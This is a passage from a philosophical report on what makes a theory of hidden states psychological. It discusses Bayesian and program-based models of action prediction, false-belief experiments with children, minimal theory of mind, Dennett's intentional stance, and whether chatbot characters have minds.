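where S is the situation, P is what the student sees, D is his desires, A is his action, and B is his beliefs, B0 before he looks and B1 afterwards. The last factor is how probable the observer thinks each combination is at the start. The others are the probability that he would see P in that situation, that seeing it would change his beliefs from B0 to B1, and that someone with those beliefs and desires would act as he did. The factor for the action requires both a belief and a desire.

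In the first experiment, sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw the path of someone looking for the best open food cart, but not the carts themselves. They knew which carts he preferred and had to work out where each cart was. If he looked at the north cart, went to see the west one and then came back, most people inferred that his favourite was in the west but closed.

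Baker and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the model. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, walking takes him no effort. Another model ignored mental states and predicted people's ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
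|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model without mistaken or uncertain beliefs predicts belief ratings badly, as expected, but its predictions about desires also became worse, which is more informative. If the model can't represent a student hoping to find the Mexican truck behind the building, it can't easily conclude that he likes Mexican food best. Removing the penalty for walking made the belief predictions worse for a similar reason, since a detour reveals what someone expects to find only if he prefers to avoid unnecessary walking.

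The movement cues predicted belief ratings almost exactly as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are poor evidence that people combine beliefs and desires. But the cues did much worse on desires and on the locations of the carts, even though they had the advantage of weights fitted separately to each experiment, ten for the first and 48 for the second.

The full model also predicted people's ratings in less detail than its correlation of 0.91 suggests. It did well at predicting how desire ratings differed between the seven types of scenario, but within a type its predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings, which hardly varied. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational person. The experiments are good evidence that people combine beliefs and desires to explain sensible behaviour, but they provide little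 evidence of how people explain behaviour that isn't sensible.

### Prediction by small programs

People may not always consider beliefs and desires when they predict what others will do. A driver who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing can predict that she will walk to the other side, even if the driver hasn't considered where she is going or why. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much everyday behaviour follows scripts like this one, and that small computer programs can predict it.

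The ROTE method treats an individual as a program with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the action, and the state then changes depending on what the individual did and observed. A program for patrolling a room, for example, might have one state for moving right until it reaches a wall and another for moving left. Such a program is a switch with more positions, and rules for moving between them. ROTE uses a language model to generate roughly thirty programs that might explain the behaviour so far, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that fit it better.

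Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. It predicted the actions of characters that followed ten scripts written by the researchers, and of ten people who acted out those scripts from descriptions. They also tested it on characters controlled by language models doing chores in a simulated house. They compared ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly, and with AutoToM, a method that infers beliefs and goals. The table gives the proportion of actions each method predicted correctly, using whichever of three small language models worked best for it. The last column gives the score expected from guessing at random among the six possible actions on the grid or the nineteen in the house.

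| Whose behaviour | ROTE | Language model alone | Beliefs and goals (AutoToM) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters on the grid | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| People on the grid | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Characters in the house | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ROTE did best every time. It was about as accurate overall as people who tried to predict the human players. The programs it wrote for one grid still predicted a character's behaviour on a different grid better than the other methods did. If a theory without beliefs or desires can do this, one might doubt that combining them is essential to understanding people.

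AutoToM's poor results in the comparison don't show that people's beliefs and goals are poor guides to what they do. AutoToM did about as well as guessing, and with two of the three language models it got nothing right, which suggests that it wasn't working properly. The tests on the grid also favoured scripts, because the human players were acting out scripts. Even there, people were better than ROTE at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, though ROTE was better at predicting routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down.

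Some of the programs do have goals and something like beliefs. In one of the researchers' own scripts, a character plans a route that visits each corner of the grid in turn and avoids coloured blocks, because it "believes" that touching them carries a penalty. The script has a limited number of internal states, but the goal and the belief-like state combine to determine the route. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, as Ryle held, then inferring a program's internal states amounts to inferring beliefs. That would follow only if the states had the right structure. A character that moves left until it meets a wall has a disposition to act, but there is little reason to credit it with a belief.

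### A difference of kind or of degree

Jha and colleagues describe a gradient from automatic to goal-directed behaviour, and expect strict lists of states and transitions to work best at the automatic end. Their evidence is mixed. In the simulated house, where characters had goals and could see only part of their surroundings, requiring a strict list lowered ROTE's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.44 with one language model, but raised it from 0.44 to 0.51 with another.

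The switch differs in kind from a state with separate parts, because a two-valued state has no parts that can change independently. But many theories about states with such parts aren't psychological. For example, a car starts only if it has both fuel in the tank and charge in the battery, which are two hidden states that can change independently.

Requiring hidden states to combine as beliefs and desires do would exclude the car, but not the thermostat with a dial. The car simply needs both fuel and charge, whereas a belief directs an individual towards what she wants. The thermostat's setting plays the part of a desire and its reading the part of a belief, and it does whatever will bring the reading closer to the setting. An observer who sees only that the heat is on can't tell whether the setting is high or the reading is low, just as the naturalist couldn't tell whether her animal wanted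 nuts or salt.

The thermostat lacks range, because its setting can combine with only one kind of reading, and only to turn the heat on or off. A hungry person's desire for food can combine with beliefs about cupboards, shops, colleagues and trains, including beliefs she acquired this morning, to produce actions she has never performed before. Range comes in degrees. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a thermostat that gains more and more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, and argues that there is no particular moment when it begins to really represent the world.

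There is also reason to doubt that a psychological theory needs several hidden states. The psychologist Henry Wellman reported that very young children explain what people do by something like desire alone. A two-year-old might say that Sam went to the cupboard because he wanted the apple, and leave out what Sam thought. The child's theory seems psychological, yet it has only one hidden state, which combines with the apple's actual location. It resembles the theory of the elaborate switch that sends an animal to any food in sight. Bennett replies that such a child uses both beliefs and desires, but takes everyone's beliefs to be the same as her own. If he is right, her theory meets the condition in a limited way, but the theory of the elaborate switch may meet it too, since an observer could also be using her own beliefs about where the food is.

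The naturalist can at least find out how widely H combines with other states. If her animals stay in the trees whenever H is high, H may be a switch. But she might find that an animal with high H that has seen a hawk over one shore goes to drink at the other. A very thirsty animal might come down even where it has seen the hawk, and one that has found a covered path to the water might use it at once. H would then combine with what each animal has seen, how much it needs to drink, and a route it has just discovered. She would have much better reason to call H fear than if it only kept the animals in the trees.

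## States that can be wrong about the world

Suppose a hawk spends the morning over the north shore of the lake and leaves at noon. An animal that watched it leave goes to the north shore to drink. Another, which was asleep at noon, goes to the south shore. The naturalist can't explain this difference by the hawk's location, since the hawk has gone. She has to suppose that the second animal has a state that represents the hawk as still there.

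On one proposal, a theory is psychological when its hidden states have content, meaning that they represent something as being so, and can misrepresent it. For example, the second animal's state represents a hawk over the north shore when there is no hawk. A simple on/off switch has no content of this kind because neither setting can be a mistake about anything.

Content is also central to the account of mindreading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires attributing attitudes, attributing their contents and grasping how the attitudes fit together. Nobody could grasp how they fit together without knowing their contents. Suppose Sally wants her toy and thinks it is in a basket. Her desire and her belief lead her to the basket only because both are about the toy. If she had thought her shoes were in the basket instead, the same desire would have led her elsewhere.

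### The false-belief test

When someone's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict their actions from the facts alone. If the toy is in the basket and Sally wants it, she will go to the basket, and the observer need not consider what she thinks. Psychologists therefore test children's understanding of belief using scenarios in which someone is mistaken.

In the sweet-box task, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published another version in 1983, which uses a puppet called Maxi. Maxi's mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard and moves it to another while he is away, and the children have to say where he will look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, none of the children between three and four gave the right answer.

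Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined the results of 178 studies of false belief, because some had found that three-year-olds could pass the task. Some versions are easier than others, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently correct, typically before they start school, though sooner in some places than in others. Many children make this change at around four.

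Three-year-olds are wrong too consistently to be guessing. A child who didn't understand the question, or had no idea how to answer it, would guess, and would be right about half the time when there are two possible answers. Three-year-olds seem to have a way of predicting what people will do that reliably gives the wrong answer when someone is mistaken.

A 2005 experiment with infants complicates this account. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed fifteen-month-olds an adult who watched a piece of melon go into one box and was away when it moved to another. How long the infants looked at different outcomes suggested that they expected her to reach into the box where she had last seen the melon. Some psychologists conclude that infants already have the concept of belief, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken tests because these demand too much of their attention, memory or language.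 Others think the infants use a simpler theory that leads to the same prediction in this case.

### How evidence could change a child's theory

A three-year-old often sees people act on false beliefs, so it is puzzling that she doesn't change her theory sooner. In *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006) tried to show that the delay could be rational. They compared two causal graphs for a story in which Sally leaves her toy in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is out.

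On the copy theory, Sally's belief always matches the toy's real location, whether or not she saw it move. The graph includes a node for her belief, but replacing it with an arrow from the toy's location to her action wouldn't change any prediction. On the perspective theory, her belief also depends on what she has seen. If she didn't see the move, she still thinks the toy is in the basket, unless she has found out some other way, which happens with probability γ.

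Both theories allow a probability ε that Sally wants something other than the toy, in which case she is equally likely to go to either place. If the toy moved while she was out, the probability that she looks in the basket is

Copy theory: ε/2

Perspective theory: (1 − ε)(1 − γ) + ε/2

Before seeing any evidence, the simulated learner expects ε to be about 1/11 and γ to be about 1/6. The two theories then make these predictions:

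| Where Sally looks | Copy theory | Perspective theory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the basket, where she left the toy | 0.05 | 0.80 | 18 to 1 for the perspective theory |
| In the box, where the toy is now | 0.95 | 0.20 | 5 to 1 for the copy theory |

Each theory makes one outcome surprising, but the surprise counts more heavily against the copy theory because there are fewer ways to explain it. If Sally goes to the basket, a copy theorist can only suppose that she didn't want the toy. If she goes to the box, a perspective theorist can suppose that too, or that her sister told her about the move.

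One such observation favours the perspective theory by 18 to 1, but most of what the child sees favours the copy theory or neither. Goodman and colleagues gave their learner batches of 27 observations. In twenty of them, the person saw the object move and went to the right place. In six, the person didn't see it move but went to the right place anyway, as parents often seem to. In the remaining one, the person didn't see it move and went to the wrong place. A learner who starts out undecided will favour the copy theory by about 20 to 1 after the first batch, and will come to favour the perspective theory only after about six batches.

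Goodman and colleagues attribute the delay to the usual penalty on flexible theories, since the perspective theory has an extra unknown, γ. The learner's initial guess about γ also matters a good deal. She expects people who missed the move to stay mistaken five times in six, but in the batches they go to the right place six times in seven. If she had started with no opinion about γ, the two theories would be about even after the first batch. So the model shows that a slow change can be rational. How slow depends on what children expect and what they see at home, which Goodman and colleagues did not measure.

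They did test the prediction that surprise affects copy theorists more. At a science museum, 49 three- and four-year-olds heard two stories about an object that moved while its owner was away. In one, the owner looked where she had left it. In the other, which the experimenters called "psychic", the owner went straight to the new place. The children predicted where each owner would look, then saw what happened and tried to explain it.

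Of the 45 children who remembered where the objects were, 15 predicted the new place in both stories and 20 predicted the old place in both. The other 10 changed their prediction between the stories. All 10 had begun as copy theorists and had just seen an owner look in the old place. This is a small number, but if being wrong had only flustered the children, some who began as perspective theorists should have changed too, and none did.

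The children's explanations fitted their predictions. Copy theorists tended to mention what the owner wanted. One said of the owner who looked in the old place, "well, that's where she wants to look." Perspective theorists more often mentioned what the owner thought or could have found out. One explained the psychic outcome by suggesting that the boy had heard his sister moving about.

### Knowing without thinking

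Chandra and colleagues describe a similar difference between memo and a smaller language, memo-junior, which lacks the commands "thinks" and "observes" but keeps "knows", "wants" and "chooses".

In the full language, a program for the sweet-box task has two variables for what is in the box. One stands for what is really there, and the other, inside the "thinks" command, stands for what the friend thinks is there. The first can have the value "pencil" while the second has the value "sweets". The "knows" command only lets the friend use the first variable, without creating a second, so whatever she knows about the box is true.

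People in memo-junior can therefore be ignorant but not mistaken. They also can't be right by luck. Suppose someone swaps the sweets in the box for a pencil and later swaps them back. A friend who has only read the label expects sweets and is right, but she would have expected them whatever was inside. A programmer can't express this with "knows", which ties the friend to the actual contents. The programmer also can't have Zoe work out from Ali's tastes which bar he has probably chosen, because that would need "thinks", which memo uses for guesses as well as mistakes.

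Memo-junior can still represent much of what young children understand. In an experiment that Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik published in 1997, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli. Children who preferred the crackers gave her the broccoli anyway. They had inferred what she wanted from the feelings she showed, and realised that their own preference was different. Chandra and colleagues can model this without using "thinks".

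It would be odd to deny that these children have a psychological theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, two-year-olds already understand how desires relate to emotions and perceptions, and what would satisfy a particular desire. A child might explain on Monday that her brother is crying because he wants the red cup, pass the sweet-box test on Wednesday, and give the same explanation on Friday. If a psychological theory had to allow for false beliefs, only the Friday explanation would count as psychology. It would be better to say that she learned more psychology during the week.

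A defender of the condition could reply that desires have content too. The brother wants to have the red cup, and he can want this when the cup is broken or someone else has it. The content of his desire then doesn't match the world, although the desire isn't mistaken. On this weaker version of the condition, a theory must posit states whose content can fail to match the world, whether or not those states can be errors.

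This makes it puzzling that children understand desires so much earlier than false beliefs, since both seem to require thinking about a situation that isn't actual. Chandra and colleagues suggest an answer. The "thinks" command contains a second description of the world, while "wants" looks ahead in the program to find what each choice would bring about. If children do something similar, they can connect a person to an outcome without considering how that person represents it. This might fall short of attributing content, and a theory of belief can be built from similarly modest parts.

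### Goals, encounters and registrations

Butterfill and Apperly (2013) begin *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* with an animal that has no idea of poison but can avoid poisonous food by avoiding food that smells bad. The smell and the poison go together often enough for the animal to benefit. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief has something like a smell, which an infant or an ape could keep track of without having the concept of belief.

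They build their answer from four principles. The first is that bodily movements form units directed to goals. A goal here is an outcome, such as getting the fruit, rather than an intention. On the simplest version, a movement has an outcome as its goal if it occurs partly because movements of its kind have brought about that outcome before.

The second principle is that an agent can act on an object only after encountering it. An agent encounters an object when the object is close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. In Hare and colleagues' experiments, a subordinate chimpanzee could use this principle to expect that a rival would not go for fruit it had never been in a position to see.

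The principle doesn't help when the rival has seen the fruit but the experimenters have since moved it. The third principle introduces registration. An agent registers an object at the place where it most recently encountered it, and the registration is correct if the object is still there. An agent can succeed in acting on an object only if it registers the object correctly. The subordinate can now expect its rival to fail, but still can't predict what the rival will do.

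The fourth principle supplies this. An agent acts as if the object were where the agent registers it. With this principle, the subordinate can predict that its rival will go to the wrong bag, and an infant can predict that the adult will reach into the box where she last saw the melon. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that infants and chimpanzees could reason this way, and that doing so would be enough to pass several tests of false belief.

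Registration can be wrong, as belief can, but it doesn't have content in the full sense. It is a relation between an agent, an object and a place. If Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, and Charly is also known as Samantha, then Mitch registers Samantha in Baltimore, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. But Mitch may believe that Charly is in Baltimore and go on searching for Samantha, because he doesn't know that they are the same person. Someone who understood only registration would not understand why he was still searching.

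As Butterfill and Apperly first define it, registration also requires a real object. It would therefore explain the case of Maxi's chocolate but not that of the sweet box, where the friend outside the room expects sweets but the box contains none for her to have encountered. Butterfill and Apperly allow that further principles could extend registration to other properties, or to kinds of thing.

### A theory of mind or of the brain?

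Butterfill and Apperly originally argued that their construction counts as a theory of mind because registration is an intervening variable with some of the causal roles of belief. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki objects to this in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”* (2013). He argues that some brain states presumably also have those causal roles and can be correct or incorrect, so the construction could equally be called a minimal theory of the brain. He adds that many animals know some of the important things water does, but crediting them with a theory of H₂O would be misleading.

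In Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* (2013), an online discussion, Butterfill conceded that not every intervening variable is mental. But he still thought that registration was a mental state or something resembling one. It comes from encounters and leads to action, much as belief comes from perception and leads to action, and it can be incorrect. He took no position on where the line between the mental and the non-mental falls, or whether it is sharp.

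He also conceded that he and Apperly should not have said outright that registrations are not representations. If any state that can be correct or incorrect is a representation, then registrations are representations.

This is a reasonable reply to the objection that registration has nothing especially mental about it, but the reply depends entirely on registration's resemblance to belief. Many other things can be correct or incorrect, and some of them resemble beliefs more closely than registration does.

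### Gauges, maps and body clocks

In many cars, the fuel gauge depends on a float in the tank. If the float sticks halfway up, the needle stays at half, the warning light stays off and the display shows a range of 200 miles, even when the tank is nearly empty. A mechanic can infer from these signs that the float has stuck. Her theory is not psychological, even though it posits a hidden state that wrongly represents the tank as half full and explains several things the car does.

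An out-of-date map has much more content than the float, which can only be higher or lower. Suppose a car's navigation system uses a map made before a flood destroyed a bridge. It directs the driver to the river because the map still shows the bridge. The map and the chosen destination together determine the route, much as a belief and a desire together determine an action. The map can also contain a kind of mistake that registration can't capture. If the mapmakers entered one village twice, under its old and new names, the system may give directions to two different places for the same village.

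People seem to think about such things differently from minds. Chandra and colleagues cite brain-scanning experiments in which a network of regions responded strongly when people read stories that required them to reason about mental representations, but not when the stories were about physical ones. Regions that process language responded equally to both. So our own way of recognising a psychological problem is evidently not just to notice that something misrepresents the world. (The experiments don't reveal what the network does respond to, and the readers already knew which of the representations were mental.)

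A common reply is that gauges and maps have only borrowed content. A float represents the fuel level because engineers designed it to and drivers use it that way, whereas Sally's belief is about her toy even if nobody interprets it. The condition could then require content that doesn't depend on a designer or a reader.

This excludes the car but not every non-psychological state. After a long flight, a traveller's body clock stays on home time for several days. It makes her alert at midnight and sleepy at noon, and it affects her temperature and hormones. Nobody designed it and nobody reads it, yet it seems natural to say that it has the time wrong. Some theories of content support this. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, as Zawidzki explains it, a state represents whatever it enables the organism to keep track of in a way that serves its biological needs. Millikan was writing about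 mental states, but a body clock keeps track of the time of day in this way too. Still, explaining jet lag by the state of the body clock belongs to physiology.

A theory can posit states with content, and states that are wrong, without being psychological, unless there is an independent reason to adopt a stricter account of content that excludes the body clock. Excluding the clock because it isn't mental would be circular, since the condition was supposed to explain the difference between mental and nonmental states.

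### Moods and pains

The condition also seems to exclude too much. A man who has felt gloomy since he woke up snaps at his children and cancels his plans for the evening. He may not be gloomy about anything. A woman with toothache chews on one side and can't concentrate. Explaining such behavior by gloom or toothache is part of folk psychology in the wide sense, but it isn't obvious that either state represents the world as being a certain way.

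Some philosophers argue that pains and moods represent things. A pain in the foot might represent damage to the foot, in which case pain felt in a foot that someone has lost misrepresents her body. A gloomy mood might represent everything as hopeless. But even if these philosophers are right, we can explain a bad temper by a toothache without agreeing with them. People gave such explanations long before anyone suggested that a toothache could be mistaken, and those explanations were already psychological. A psychological theory therefore doesn't need to attribute content to every hidden state it posits.

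A psychological theory may still need to attribute content to some of its hidden states. Gloom leads a man to cancel his plans partly because it makes him expect a miserable evening, and the woman with toothache wants it to stop and thinks a dentist could help. Without such thoughts and wants, there would be much less reason to call the theory psychological. If the naturalist knew only that H makes an animal chew on one side and hold its head low, she could call H pain, but she could explain everything she had seen equally well by calling it an infected tooth.

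## Usefulness as the test

On a pragmatic proposal, a theory is psychological when it is useful to treat its hidden states as mental. The naturalist could then ask which name for H helps her, rather than which is correct. If calling H "pain" leads her to check whether the animal now avoids the place where it hurt itself, and it does, the name has been useful. She could apply this test without deciding what content is, or whether a body clock has any.

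### Legitimate and useful

McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

McCarthy's examples of usefulness include a large computer that many people share. When a user complains that it won't run his program, an engineer might wonder whether the system believes that the user has just had his turn, or that he has used up his allowance. She can often test such guesses while knowing little about the system's inner workings. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs in this way could help even someone who had the entire program, because she usually can't see its current state, and a full simulation might be a billion times too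 slow.

Ascribing mental states to something can be legitimate without being very useful, as McCarthy granted for the thermostat. So he would not have used usefulness to decide whether an ascription is correct. He thought mental terms help most with things whose structure nobody knows well. The pragmatic proposal turns his account of when mental terms are useful into an account of what makes a theory psychological.

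The naturalist, at least, can't use his standard of legitimacy in its place. To find out whether "afraid" expresses the same information about her animals as it does about a person, she would have to know what it expresses about a person, and her people have no such word.

McCarthy also proposed that if two ascriptions account equally well for what a thing does, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs and fewer changes of belief. A stone does nothing, so the best ascription gives it no beliefs.

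### The lectern

Dennett builds a theory of belief around prediction. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. They would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium.

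Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

In one of his examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and tells him to buy some wine. A listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate many things, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away.

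Dennett uses the lectern in the room where he is speaking to consider whether almost anything would qualify as a believer on this account. We could say the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't. But we already knew that it would stay where it was, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett therefore has a reason to exclude the lectern, because the ascription predicts nothing new.

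### What makes a pattern real

Usefulness seems to depend on who is using the theory. If Martians could predict everything people do from physics alone, they would not need a theory of beliefs and desires. It would be strange if people therefore had no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would still miss the pattern unless they saw that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market.

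*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses information theory to explain what makes a pattern real. A picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the picture consists of regular stripes with nine stray dots, a shorter description gives the stripes and then lists the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes only 90. If half the dots were random exceptions, the list would take thousands of bits, and describing the stripes would save nothing. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

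He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square turns off. Some groups of squares, called gliders, travel across the grid, repeating a cycle of shapes every four steps. With about ten trillion squares, one could build a computer out of gliders and similar parts and program it to play chess. An observer could then predict the grid's future by updating every square. She could also predict the computer's next move by asking what a good player would do, which is far quicker but sometimes wrong.

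### What mental words would add to H

The same measure applies to the two creatures that may share a single H. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits to record an event of probability p, so an event with a one-in-eight chance takes three bits. Suppose the creatures really do share a state, and a learner records their eight responses each day with a code based on her theory. Her average record has these lengths:

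| Theory | Bits a day |
|---|---|
| Every response is a coin toss | 8.0 |
| Each creature has its own H | 5.6 |
| The creatures share one H | 4.7 |

She also has to state the theory, but only once, so over a long enough record it saves more bits than it takes to state. The shared-state model therefore describes a real pattern. Calling H "hunger" or "battery charged" would not change the number of bits saved.

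Mental vocabulary could help the learner predict the pair's behavior if the two creatures did more. Suppose she hides food where only the first creature can see it, and the second, which has seen and heard nothing, walks straight to the hiding place. When she blocks one creature's path, the other goes instead. She could have predicted where each creature would go by treating the pair as one agent that wants food and knows where it is, but not by positing a state that is only on or off. The pragmatic test would then count her hive-mind theory as psychological, regardless of how many bodies the mind had.

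The switch makes the animal stay in the trees, groom its left side first and answer calls with two barks. Since these always occur together, an observer needs only one bit to record all three. She could add that the animal wants to groom its left side first and thinks two barks are the proper reply. But she would be choosing these attitudes to fit what she already knew, as with the lectern. The difference is that the switch itself is useful to her, even though describing it in mental terms adds nothing.

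Dennett gives another reason to leave out such a description. An engineer could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed equally well, so little about its states ties them to temperature. Similarly, a toymaker could use the animal's switch to make a robot march and play a tune, so nothing about the switch itself makes it a state about grooming.

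### Weather, disease and lightning

Being useful doesn't make a theory psychological, because usefulness is a reason to hold any theory. Meteorologists use theories of air pressure to forecast storms, and doctors use theories of infection to decide whom to treat, but neither kind of theory is psychological.

A defender of the proposal can answer that the gain in prediction has to come from the mental vocabulary itself. Saying that a storm wants to reach the coast doesn't improve a forecast. But someone listening to Mrs Gardner would have no practical way to predict that a bottle of wine will arrive without thinking about what people want and believe.

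This reply works for the weather, but lightning is a harder case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so the way to protect a water pump is to give the lightning a better, more obvious path. Dennett also recommends that people in areas with late storms plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. Both pieces of advice are useful, and the mental vocabulary makes them easy to follow. Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works a little in such cases, and he doubts that anyone could draw a principled line between real believers and things we merely treat as believers. But the electrician's theory is about electricity, even though he describes it in terms of wanting.

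The defender might say that the electrician could talk about electrical resistance instead and lose nothing, whereas nobody has a workable substitute for beliefs and desires in Mrs Gardner's case. Whether a theory is psychological would then depend on what other theories are available. If scientists one day learned to predict what dinner guests will do more easily from brain scans, "he is bringing wine because she asked him to" would stop being a psychological explanation. It would be more natural to say that they had found a better explanation than the psychological one.

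The gain also probably does not come from the vocabulary. Suppose Mrs Gardner's listener replaced "believes" with "B" and "wants" with "D", and kept all her rules about how people acquire these states and act on them. She would still expect the wine, because her predictions depend on those rules. Under them, what people see and hear affects B, and people do what would bring about D if B were correct. She is therefore still using hidden states that combine to produce choices and can be wrong about the world. So the best version of the pragmatic test relies on conditions from earlier in this report. The naturalist can use it to judge whether a theory with those features is worth applying to her animals, but the features themselves would have to make the theory psychological.

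Mental words help people who already know some psychology. If a reader of the naturalist's notebook suggests that H is fear, the naturalist can ask what else frightened animals do and look for it. McCarthy compares this to codebreaking. Nobody can prove that a coded message has only one solution, but two solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The naturalist's early notes about H are like a very short message because they make equally good sense whether H is fear or a parasite. She needs more kinds of observation before one reading fits much better than the other.

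### Two minds or four

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) use prediction and economy to decide how many minds are present. In their example, two friends, Roberta and Callum, play Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen who can't stand bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a bard who answers every question with a rambling speech about the meaning of life.

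Callum can predict what Roberta's character, the queen, will do from the queen's wish to keep order at court. One theory of the game therefore includes four minds, those of the two players and their two characters. Another includes only the players' minds, and explains the queen's actions by Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about what her character is like. If both theories predict the game equally well, Keeling and Street prefer the one with fewer minds. That theory also covers more, since it still applies after the game ends and explains what happens if Roberta does something wildly out of character and Callum stops playing to object.

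The two-mind theory isn't much shorter than the four-mind theory, even though it posits fewer minds, because it still has to describe Roberta's idea of the queen in enough detail to predict what the queen will say. The better reason to prefer the two-mind theory is that it covers situations the four-mind theory doesn't.

A person using a chatbot talks to a character, such as a helpful assistant. Keeling and Street reject the idea that the language model writing the replies has a mind and plays this character the way an actor plays a role. Their reasons are that different models, or different copies of one model, may write successive replies, and that a model's output outside conversations doesn't look like the work of a single coherent agent.

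On one view, only the user has a mind, and the chatbot's character is a projection. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds a view of this kind. He argues that the lasting companion is an illusion, noting that computers in different cities may process successive steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street compare the character with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson moves only when something pushes him, so wondering what Wilson wants doesn't help Chuck predict anything. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about Wilson's opinions. But two users who expect a chatbot's character to refuse a request can make the request, and both will learn the same thing from the reply.

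Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind of its own. They locate it in the conversation rather than in any one model, so it can continue when another model takes over. They assume for the sake of argument that efficient, accurate and robust prediction is enough for having mental states, and they do not claim that the character is conscious. They also allow that a simple character may not need a psychological explanation. If someone tells a chatbot to be a pirate, the instruction alone may be enough to predict its nautical clichés.

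A sceptic could extend this last point to richer characters. On her theory, a mindless system continues each conversation as a certain sort of person would. She would still predict the next reply by thinking about what such a person believes and wants, so her predictions would match those of Keeling and Street. They can answer that if being predictable in this way is enough for having a mind, the character she describes has one. The argument therefore depends heavily on this assumption, which they don't try to defend.

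Predictive success and simplicity may not always settle which of two accounts is better. Dennett imagines two observers who give different accounts of what a woman named Ella thinks and wants. Both predict her behavior well, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Dennett holds that if neither observer can find a pattern in the mistakes, no deeper fact makes one account correct.

In all these cases, people are choosing among theories that are already psychological. The four-mind theory of the game explains what happens by the wishes of a queen and a bard, and would do so even if everyone rejected it. Chuck's theory of Wilson is useless for predicting what the ball will do, which is a reason to think it false. But a false theory can still be psychological, and this one is, because it is about a friend's thoughts and feelings.

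### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett's account leaves open whether beliefs are hidden states at all. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that believing something is a tendency to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin skates warily, warns others, agrees when people say the ice is thin, shudders, and imagines disasters. On this view, to say that he has the belief is to say that he is prone to do these things, not that something further inside him causes them. They belong together because the description of each involves thin ice.

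Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that ordinary people understand a belief as explaining an action by fitting it into a pattern. For example, his niece freely admits to her mother that she has done something wrong, because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. In Curry's view, the belief explains the confession by fitting it into a pattern in which she also tells her mother about everything important in her life, feels safe with her, and expects her to forgive.

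Ryle compared explaining actions by mental states with saying that a glass broke because it was brittle. A stone, not the brittleness, produced the break, but the break depended on the brittleness because a tougher glass would have survived. Curry accepts that actions depend on beliefs in this way. For example, his niece would not have confessed if she had not believed that her mother loved her. He denies only that good evidence shows people think of beliefs as parts of an inner mechanism that produces behaviour.

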